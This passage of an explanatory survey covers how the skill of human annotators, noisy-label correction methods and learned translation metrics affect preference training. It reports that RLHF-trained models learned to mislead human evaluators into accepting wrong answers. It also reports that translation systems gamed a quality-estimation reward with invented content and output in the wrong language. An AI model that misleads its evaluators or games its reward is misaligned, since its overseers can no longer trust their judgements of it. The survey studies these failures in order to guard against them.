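| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd found more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd found the fewest.

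It is less certain that assertive answers really contained more errors. The sample covered five styles, including simple and complex language, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a handful of answers and could be due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

The size of the crowd's shortfall also depends on how the researchers counted errors. They collected four judgements per answer and mostly used the majority verdict, so an error that only one worker noticed didn't count. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for a list of errors. The researchers weren't specialists in every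 subject either, so much of their advantage may have come from taking more care.

Overall quality ratings did correlate with ratings of assertiveness, at 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, because good answers may also sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that training on preferences increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways.

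Some errors are very hard to notice without knowing the subject. One answer in the study, a recipe for sloe gin, describes sloes as "prune plums". Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, but someone who has never made the drink would have little reason to look this up.

### Crowd workers and English teachers

Judging a short story doesn't require outside facts, so a crowd worker should be at less of a disadvantage. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers on 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. GPT-2's stories often wandered off the prompt within a few sentences. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

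The table shows how many points higher people rated the human stories than GPT-2's. When crowd workers saw one story at a time, the result depended on which of three days' ratings of the human stories the researchers used, so that column gives a range.

| Quality | Crowd, one at a time | Crowd, side by side | Teachers, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
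| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Crowd workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished human stories from those written by GPT-2, a rather poor language model. When they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they found about two-thirds of the gap that teachers found on every quality except grammar, where there was no gap. As with error marking in translation, a better display made up for much of the missing expertise.

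The comparison favoured the teachers in one respect. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, whereas each batch of crowd ratings came from new workers. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale, but most crowd workers rated only one or two, too few to know how good the other stories were.

The order in which the teachers rated the stories probably doesn't explain their result. They rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, which could have made GPT-2's look worse. But in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three other teachers rated a shuffled mix of both and still preferred the human stories on everything except grammar.

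Low effort also explains some of the gap. On average, 42% of the crowd ratings came from people whose median time was under 40 seconds per task. On the second day, removing these people's ratings raised the average coherence score for the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. All the workers had passed the usual filters of an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 accepted tasks, but those filters are weak because clients rarely reject work.

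Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost about $188 from the teachers and $144 from the crowd workers. At these prices, a developer who needs judgements of ordinary writing can easily afford the extra 30% for raters who can tell the texts apart.

### More wrong answers accepted after training

The studies described so far show that people overlook errors, but they don't show that training a model on people's judgements makes this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training.

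In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's assessments of similar arguments and another that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. The researchers didn't have enough human assessments of programs to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check designed to imitate human evaluators.

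The evaluators for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code and write tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The middle columns below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

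| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Judgements in error, before | Judgements in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, automatic check | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance. They tried just as hard after the model was trained, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Most individual evaluators also got worse, from 71% of them in the first row to 90% in the last.

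The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The problem is the over-optimisation expected from the arithmetic of noisy preferences, and the researchers measured it on real people.

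Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, so their results don't show whether experts would have caught the errors. Their evaluators were experienced at the tasks but short of time. Presumably, a crowd worker with one minute per answer would do worse, and a specialist with an afternoon would do better. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or earlier.

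The Chatbot Arena result also matters for public leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes. In the second row, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with almost no gain in correctness. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not Arena voters, but they had a passage to check the answer against and a bonus for judging correctly. Voters who have neither could easily reward the same kind of change, so a model could climb the ranking without becoming more accurate.

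### Questions that need a specialist

In professional subjects, even knowing the right answer may not be enough to judge a response. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge answers to questions about images. Many of the questions are mathematical or come from college-level exams in 30 subjects, including medicine and business. For each question, the researchers picked an answer that reached the correct result, and three specialists, paid $250 an hour, checked its reasoning.

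The specialists rejected 40% of these answers because the reasoning was flawed. A non-expert checking them against the answer key would have accepted them all. A student or patient who relies on the explanation needs it to be right, and a model rewarded only for its final results can learn to give bad arguments. The study had no lay group, so although it shows how often there are flaws to miss, it doesn't show how often non-experts would miss them.

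Even highly paid annotators needed better instructions. In pilot rounds, all three annotators gave the same verdict on correctness 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for serious omissions as well as errors, and to ignore doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was oil or water. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so any two annotators agreed about 74% of the time before the new instructions and 83% after. The 74% is barely higher than the agreement rate among annotators who compared summaries in 2020, though the tasks are very different.

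Experts can also be asked to judge answers outside their speciality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research reports, had experts review cases where they had disagreed with a language model about whether material was relevant. Experts from a neighbouring field switched to the model's verdict significantly more often than those whose speciality matched the question (*p* = 0.004). They may have been right to switch, since the model's explanation sometimes clarified details they didn't know. But if the model was wrong, they were less able to tell, so developers may need to hire annotators with a particular speciality rather than just "a doctor" or "a lawyer".

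People who want an answer for their own work have the same difficulty. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attributed to their wordy, chatty style.

### Are easy and stylistic comparisons safe?

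Non-experts could judge only the comparisons that are easy or purely a matter of style and leave the rest to specialists. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, gives this approach some support. It cites a study that recommended experts for judging whether a text is useful and free of redundancy, but found crowd workers suitable for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

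Some of the results above also fit this pattern. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with each other much more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) than about factual errors (0.64). They also estimated that 3.9% of assertive answers went off topic, close to the researchers' estimate of 5.3%.

Non-experts also did well at judging summaries. In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, which is within the range of the researchers' agreement with each other (about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest). The annotators had detailed instructions and regular feedback, and they could compare each summary with the original text, as a bilingual reader can compare a translation with its source.

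But non-experts can also fail at tasks that look easy. Noticing repetition takes no specialist knowledge, yet the crowd found it in only 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In answers written in complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. The numbers of answers are small, but an impressive style seems to hide repetition as well as factual mistakes. Crowd workers who saw GPT-2's stories one at a time also mostly failed to tell them from human ones, which should have been easy.

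Crowd workers and teachers reached the same conclusion about GPT-2 only on grammar, where neither group found a difference. This is weak evidence that crowd workers can judge grammar, because random clicking would have given the same result.

Annotators agree somewhat more often when they are asked narrower questions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed on 61.7% of pairs when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. They no longer had to decide how much safety was worth how much helpfulness, a question on which reasonable people differ. However, they could still agree on a wrong judgement if the same confident answer fooled them all.

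People may also disagree about style for good reasons. Anthropic hired professional writers to write example answers for its assistant, and crowd workers preferred its trained model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time. The company warns against reading much into this. Other professional writers might have chosen differently, and it isn't obvious that their taste should count for more than the readers'.

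The larger difficulty is knowing which comparisons are purely stylistic. Two answers about a medicine may seem to differ only in tone when one of them gives the wrong dose, and an annotator who doesn't notice the error won't know to send the comparison to an expert. Someone has to check the facts before deciding that two answers differ only in style.

Developers could divide the work between specialists and non-experts by adapting the procedure Yasunaga and colleagues used for general questions. Their annotators first judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers kept a preference as a matter of taste only if both answers were correct or both were wrong. A developer could have specialists check correctness and non-experts compare only the answers that passed. If a question had four correct answers, specialists would check those four, and non-experts could then compare up to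 six pairs.

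## How can training correct for unreliable annotators?

A developer who already has judgements from people of mixed skill can try to correct them statistically. Some methods give more weight to accurate annotators, and others change the training formula to allow for mistakes. These methods can remove errors that vary from person to person, but errors that people share are much harder to correct.

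### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer who knew the right answers could easily measure each annotator's accuracy, and one who knew the accuracies could work out the most likely answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating both together. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, describe how it works. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at the answers, then alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

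1. Assume the current answers are right, and estimate how accurate each annotator is.
2. Assume those accuracies are right, and recalculate how likely each answer is.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label the same ten translations as good or bad. They all agree on three. On the other seven, Anna is in the minority once, Ben twice and Carla four times. Measured against the majority label, Anna is 90% accurate, Ben 80% and Carla 60%.

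On the translation where Anna was outvoted, either she is right and the other two are wrong, which has a relative probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, or she is wrong and they are right, which has a relative probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. If good and bad translations are equally common, Anna's label has a 0.072/0.12 = 60% chance of being correct. Recalculating all ten answers this way changes the estimated accuracies to 89%, 76% and 50%, so Carla's labels now get almost no weight.

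The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer. The probability that the true answer is *k* is

$$P(k\mid \text{labels})=\frac{q_k\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k z_j}}{\sum_{k'} q_{k'}\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k' z_j}}$$

Here *q*ₖ is the share of items whose true answer is *k*, *z*ⱼ is the label from annotator *j*, and π is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the answer is *k*.

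Estimating separate rates for good and bad translations is useful when annotators are lenient. If someone accepts 95% of good translations but also 60% of bad ones, their label of "good" raises the odds that a translation is good by a factor of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Their label of "bad" raises the odds that it is bad by a factor of 0.40/0.05 = 8. The method therefore corrects for carelessness and also for one person's leniency, much as standardising does for ratings.

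Estimating annotators' reliability by comparing their labels with the majority label requires several labels per item. Khetan and colleagues note that developers rarely collect more than three to five, and that the improvement over a majority vote is then small. With only one label per item, that label is always the majority label, so every annotator gets a perfect reliability estimate.

### How much should each vote count?

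Each label in the example multiplied the odds of an answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the annotator's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, and the best weight for an annotator whose errors are independent of everyone else's is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a crowd worker who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The expert outweighs two crowd workers (1.69) but not three (2.54). If three crowd workers disagree with the expert, the expert has a 41% chance of being right.

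When three such workers all agree, they are right 93% of the time. Their majority is right only 78% of the time overall, because that figure includes two-to-one splits. In a split, two of the votes cancel out and the expert easily outweighs the third.

An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts in favour of the other answer. But the weights are correct only if annotators' errors are independent. If three annotators accept the same fluent mistranslation for the same reason, the formula still treats their votes as three separate pieces of evidence, and they can outvote the translator who noticed the mistake.

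### Several labels per item, or more items?

A developer with money for 3,000 labels could collect one label each for 3,000 items or three each for 1,000. A rough way to compare these plans is to assume that errors flip labels at random. The amount of data needed then grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate, so each label is worth about (1 − 2*e*)² of an error-free one.

If annotators are right 70% of the time, each label is worth 0.16 error-free labels, so 3,000 labels are worth 480. Combining the same labels into 1,000 majority votes of three lowers the error rate to about 22% and makes each resulting label worth 0.32, but the total falls to 323. Majority voting is wasteful partly because it treats a 2–1 vote the same as a unanimous one.

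The answer changes if the items cost money. If obtaining an item costs as much as labelling it once, the same budget buys 3,000 items with one label each or 1,500 with three, and the two plans are about equally good (480 and 484). Khetan and colleagues report a similar conclusion by Sheng and colleagues in 2008, that the value of repeated labels depends on the relative cost of items and labels. Translations and chatbot answers are cheap to generate, which favours labelling more of them once each.

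When each item has only one label, a developer can't find careless annotators by checking whether annotators agree with each other. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on all the labels, estimate each annotator's error rates from how often their labels differ from the model's predictions, and train again with more weight on the reliable annotators. If some annotators are always right and the rest choose at random, the model learns mainly from the consistent labels, so its predictions match the careful annotators' labels more often.

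Khetan and colleagues prove that one label per item is the better plan once annotators are accurate enough. Their image classification experiments support this when unlabelled images cost almost nothing. They simulated annotators for ImageNet and CIFAR10 and used real crowd labels for MS-COCO. The approach requires that each annotator label many items and that the model not memorise wrong labels. It also can't correct a mistake that most annotators make consistently, because the model learns the mistake too and the annotators who make it then look accurate.

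### Choosing whom to ask

By the same arithmetic, a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.64, or four labels from crowd workers who are right 70% of the time, so it makes sense to pay the expert up to four times as much per label. In the English–Russian study of error marking, experts cost about seven and a half times as much as bilingual speakers. At a similar price ratio, crowd labels would be better value for ordinary items. But on items where crowd workers are right only 40% of the time, adding more of their labels makes the result worse, and an expert is worth almost any price.

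Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much it helps to send each question to the annotator best able to answer it. They trained simulated robots to balance a pole and to walk, using feedback from four simulated teachers who compared pairs of movements. Each teacher was reliable about some movements and nearly random about others. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs. Higher rewards are better.

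| Choice of teacher and question | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, similar movements | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, mixed criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most expert teacher clearly helped with walking. The gain in balancing was less certain, because results varied so much between runs that the difference was less than twice its standard error.

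The criteria in the last two rows address questions that no teacher can answer well because the two movements belong to different teachers' specialities. A developer who asks an annotator to compare a legal answer with a medical one would have the same problem. Comparing similar movements avoids it, but the model may learn little from the answers. The mixed criteria therefore also favour questions on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

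The program had access to each teacher's exact reliability on every question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with people. The results therefore show how much a developer could gain from knowing what each teacher is good at, but they don't show how to get that information.

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate each trainer's reliability as feedback arrives and request feedback only on the actions where the program's uncertainty is highest. Their program learned faster in most tasks, including one on controlling blood glucose, but the trainers were simulated and the results are preliminary. This strategy could also overlook fluent mistranslations, since a reward model that has learned to score them highly may show no uncertainty about them.

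### Correcting for a known flip rate

Another approach changes the training formula instead of the labels. If a developer knows that a fraction *e* of preferences flipped at random, training can minimise

$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{recorded label})-e\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

where ℓ is the usual penalty. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this kind of correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

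To see why it works, suppose the reward model scores "I gave my usual talk" one point above "I thought my usual talk". The usual penalty is 0.31 if an annotator chose "gave" and 1.31 if they chose "thought". With *e* = 0.3, the corrected penalties are

$$\frac{0.7\times0.31-0.3\times1.31}{0.4}\approx-0.44,\qquad \frac{0.7\times1.31-0.3\times0.31}{0.4}\approx2.06$$

If the annotator really preferred "gave", the data records this 70% of the time and the reverse 30% of the time. The average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as without flips. With enough data, training therefore recovers the full gaps between scores, which random flips would otherwise shrink.

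However, the two possible penalties are now 2.5 points apart instead of 1, so the effect of each label on training has 2.5² = 6.25 times the variance. A 30% flip rate increases the amount of data needed by the same factor. At a flip rate of 45%, the variance is 100 times as high. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the information lost to the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks with more data, but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*) when preferences flip.

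The correction also depends on knowing *e*. Suppose nine people in ten prefer "gave" and 10% of preferences flip. Then 82% of the recorded preferences favour "gave". A developer who assumes a flip rate of 30% in effect calculates that (0.82 − 0.3)/0.4 = 130% of people prefer it. No finite gap between the scores fits a share above 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Assuming too low a rate is safer, because it only leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected.

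Chowdhury and colleagues report that their method resisted noise better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and Anthropic's conversation data. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two methods on preference data with an unknown flip rate. In tests that adjusted for answer length, a Llama 3 model trained with the correction won 37.3% of comparisons with reference answers, against 40.8% for ordinary DPO. For a Mistral model, the two methods were nearly equal (28.1% and 28.5%).

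Khetan and colleagues avoid the unstable weights by averaging the penalties for both possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. If an annotator is right 70% of the time, the recorded answer gets a weight of 0.7 and its reverse 0.3. This worked better than the unbiased correction in their image tests, where the model only had to pick the right category, but it doesn't restore the gaps between scores. For preferences, it would shrink the better output's lead a second time. In the example with a 30% flip rate and a 90% true preference, the lead would fall from 16 percentage points to 6.

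### Discounting labels that look wrong

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can look for individual labels that seem wrong. Ordinary DPO instead gives a preference more weight the more strongly it contradicts the model's scores. This makes sense when labels are accurate, but it also gives flipped labels a large effect. If the model already scores "gave" two points above "thought", a preference for "thought" has a weight of 0.88 and a preference for "gave" has a weight of 0.12.

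Liang and colleagues reduce the weight when the disagreement becomes very large and periodically discard the preferences with the highest penalties. They report that randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most four percentage points. But the method can't distinguish a flipped label from a correct one that contradicts what the model has learned, so it may discard an expert's correct labels first, as a filter based on agreement may.

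### Learning scores and reliability together

Several recent methods apply Dawid and Skene's idea directly to preference training. *RE-PO* gives each annotator a reliability η and calculates the probability *w* that each recorded preference is correct:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded preference. Training then gives the recorded preference a weight of *w* and its reverse a weight of 1 − *w*. Each annotator's new reliability is the average *w* of their labels, and the process repeats as the model improves.

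This works like the weighted vote, with the model's score gap counted as an extra vote. The log-odds of *w*, the probability that the preference is correct, are the model's score gap plus the annotator's weight. If the model scores the rejected answer one point higher, a preference from someone with a reliability of 0.9 still has a 77% chance of being correct. The same preference from someone with a reliability of 0.6 has only a 36% chance, so training mostly pushes the model toward the rejected answer.

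Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe annotators differently. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a competence β between −1 and 1:

$$P(\text{prefers }1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_1-r_2)}}$$

An annotator with β = 1 follows the usual formula, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse item. When two items' scores differ by one point, an annotator with β = 0.5 chooses the better one 62% of the time, compared with 73% for an annotator with β = 1. When the scores differ by four points, the annotator with β = 0.5 is right 88% of the time. This model is more realistic than a fixed flip rate because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious.

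The table compares treating annotators equally with estimating their reliability. All these annotators were real people.

| Task | Annotators | Treated equally | Reliability estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older (Shejole and colleagues) | 4,091 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Which passage is harder to read (Shejole and colleagues) | 624 | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Chatbot answers, Mistral (Cao and colleagues) | 227 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
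| Chatbot answers, Llama 3 (Cao and colleagues) | 227 | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The first two rows show how often the learned scores ordered two items correctly, according to people's real ages or standard reading levels. The last two show how often a language model preferred the trained chatbot's answers to reference answers, again adjusted for length.

The gain on faces is tiny, probably because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed test questions with obvious answers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workers, methods that estimated reliability held up much better than those that didn't. Estimating reliability therefore helps most when nobody has screened the annotators. Even without added spammers, none of the eight methods they compared on the faces exceeded 79.2%. One likely reason is that some people look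 older or younger than they are, which misleads careful workers too.

The gains for chatbots are larger, but they may not come from telling annotators apart. Cao and colleagues also tested their method on data with no record of who had made each choice, so the method treated all labels as coming from one annotator. The length-adjusted win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting doubtful labels, whoever gave them.

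The improvement also depends on the reliability the method assumes at the start. The 35.5% came from a starting value of 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 each gave about 31%, which is still better than ordinary DPO, but by less than half as much. Cao and colleagues reported their main results with the value that did best on this benchmark, so a developer should probably expect a smaller gain on new data.

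In a separate test on copies of a dataset with artificial random errors added, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. GPT-4o's choices served as the correct answers.

Some disagreements aren't mistakes, and a single reliability value can't represent them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward components for robot movements and combines them differently for each recording, so one component can favour smoothness and another speed. With real crowd labels, the method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task. It addresses conflicting criteria but doesn't estimate which annotators are accurate.

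### When everyone makes the same mistake

In Shejole and colleagues' formula, the probability that an annotator prefers one item over another depends only on the product of the annotator's β and the score gap between the items. Flipping the sign of every score and every β therefore leaves every probability unchanged. As a result, the formula fits the data equally well whether most annotators are right or most consistently prefer the worse item.

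*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a positive or negative trust value for each annotator. All items start with equal scores and all annotators with equal trust, so the first step of training follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who always preferred the worse item, the method learned the right scores in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who preferred the worse item, it got the scores backwards in every run and gave the reliable annotator negative trust.

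Few real annotators are wrong about everything, but many could be wrong about the same kind of item. Suppose nine crowd workers and a translator judge the same translations, and one in five is a fluent mistranslation that only the translator rejects. They agree on the rest. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the translator is 80% accurate and the crowd workers are 100% accurate. Further rounds don't change these estimates, because the crowd workers' answers already fit them exactly.

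The labels would be identical whether the nine crowd workers had missed a reversed meaning or the translator had wrongly rejected good translations, so no formula that uses only the labels can distinguish the two cases.

The missing information has to come from another source, such as the language model's existing knowledge in *RE-PO*. That knowledge helps only if the model is right where the annotators are wrong. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels. Developers can also correct a shared bias if they know its cause. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a method that estimates how much features such as an item's position on the screen influenced each choice. This works for position because position is unrelated to quality. A confident tone is harder to correct for because it sometimes goes with a better answer.

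Otherwise, the developer needs some labels that are trustworthy for another reason, such as a translator's careful check against the source. A few dozen can be enough if they cover the right items. On 50 fluent mistranslations, a crowd worker who is right 40% of the time would get about 20 right, compared with about 35 for one who is right 70% of the time, and chance alone rarely produces a difference that large. But if only one translation in five is a fluent mistranslation, a random sample of 50 would contain about ten, and the expected scores of four and seven would be too close to tell apart reliably. The developer would need about 250 random translations, or some idea of which ones are likely to be fluent mistranslations.

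## Can models help or replace non-expert judges?

Expert labels are too expensive to collect for every output, but developers can reuse existing ones. Researchers train neural networks on the human scores and error markings from WMT's campaigns to predict how a person would score a new translation. One such metric, COMET, compares a translation with a human reference. COMET-QE uses only the source and the translation. Scoring a translation without a reference is called quality estimation.

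Researchers built these metrics to compare systems, but developers can also use them as reward models. This is attractive because in 2020 many metrics already matched the professionals' ranking more closely than WMT's official crowd scores did.

### Learned metrics as rewards

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used learned metrics to select the best sentence pairs from large, noisy training sets, to reward the system during reinforcement learning, and to pick the best of 100 candidate translations for each sentence. These are the results of the first two uses for English to German. BLEURT is another learned metric, and higher is better for all three scores.

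| Training | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4.5 million sentence pairs | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| Random selection | 34.43 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| Best 500,000 according to COMET-QE | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 |
| Best 500,000, then BLEU as the reward | 35.55 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Best 500,000, then COMET-QE as the reward | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 |

Selecting better training data produced the whole improvement in BLEURT. Reinforcement learning with COMET-QE then added half a point of BLEU and 1.2 points of COMET. Rewarding BLEU gave slightly higher scores on both learned metrics, so this table is weak evidence for Ramos and colleagues' conclusion that learned metrics make better rewards than BLEU. A clearer practical advantage of COMET-QE is that it needs no reference translations, so a developer can train on any text in the source language.

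Using one metric to pick the best of 100 candidate translations raised scores on that metric, but often not on the other metrics. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from picking translations that the metric scored too highly.

### High scores for the wrong language

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which training repeatedly rewarded such errors. In each round, the system produced eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, a quality estimation model scored them, and the system trained on the highest-scoring translation of each sentence. With one quality estimation model, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings.

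A Chinese heading about the rules for drinking Red Label whisky shows how this can happen. A correct English translation scored 2.84, while one that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the system was supposed to translate into English. These errors were rare at first, but whenever one had the highest score it became a training example, and in some runs they became much more common late in training.

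A metric that ranks ordinary translations better than non-experts do can still make mistakes that no non-expert would make. Any crowd worker who read English would have rejected the German sentence at a glance. The quality estimation model had presumably seen few such errors in training, because the systems in WMT's campaigns rarely produce output in the wrong language.

The researchers' solution was to subtract a penalty *P* from the reward:

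$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language or far too long or short}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set *P* to infinity, so a translation with either fault could never be chosen over one without it. The table gives average BLEURT scores for the general language model Llama-2-7B and the dedicated translation model NLLB. "DA" and "MQM" are two versions of COMET-QE. The DA version was trained on WMT's direct assessments, which are plain scores, many of them from crowd workers and researchers. The MQM version was trained on these scores and then on MQM annotations.

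| Languages paired | Model | Before | DA | DA with penalty | MQM | MQM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with German and Chinese | Llama | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| English with German and Chinese | NLLB | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Ukrainian with English and Czech | Llama | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Ukrainian with English and Czech | NLLB | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 51.9 | 65.6 |

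The most worrying result is in the last row, where training on the DA version without the penalty lowered BLEURT by 18 points but raised COMET from 71.2 to 73.6. A developer who used COMET to check the result would have thought that training had worked. COMET and COMET-QE are similar models, and He and colleagues suspect that both are vulnerable to translations in the wrong language. They also warn that most good metrics are trained on the same WMT judgements, so one metric is a poor check on another.

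He and colleagues therefore had professional translators compare Llama's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the penalty. The translators judged the new version worse in only 7.5% of translations into Chinese and 12.7% of those into English. The researchers grouped the rest as "better or equal", so these totals are stronger evidence that training did little harm than that it helped much.

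The table also gives a rough comparison of how different annotators' ratings affect a reward model. With the penalty, adding professional MQM annotations raised the scores for German and Chinese by 0.6 points for Llama and 6.3 for NLLB. For Ukrainian and Czech, it lowered them by 4.7 and 0.3 points. This may be because MQM annotations cover few language pairs, and the extra training made the metric worse at the others. If so, many ordinary ratings in the languages being translated can be more useful than expert annotations in other languages.

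Training on the metric also needed little data. For the Ukrainian language pairs, about 10,000 sentences without translations improved Llama more than further training on up to 3 million translated sentence pairs, though the translated pairs came from an automatic web crawl and were probably of poor quality.

### Checking the metric on good translations

A metric that detects gross errors may still be unable to rank two good translations. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) tests this before using a metric to build a large preference dataset. Professional linguists rated the output of strong systems on a scale with seven labelled points that combined accuracy and grammar. They could place a rating between points to show a slight preference, or give equally good translations the same score. The researchers compared the metrics with 1,000 of these ratings for English to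 German and 1,000 for Chinese to English. Collecting every preference from linguists would have cost too much, so the researchers used their ratings to check whether a metric could replace them.

Some metrics mark individual errors, which makes more detailed rewards possible. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) proposes rewards based on how severe each error is. Using MQM's weights, for example, a developer could give "thought" in "I thought my usual talk" a reward of −5 and a minor grammar error −1. As with human markings, any error the metric misses would receive no penalty.

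### People with search engines and chatbots

Models can also help people judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI cleaned up 40 million public preferences between chatbot answers and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but were responsible for the final decision.

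Language models then labelled many more pairs. For each one, the researchers retrieved similar pairs that people had already labelled and included them in the model's instructions as examples. The table shows how often different methods matched the annotators' original labels:

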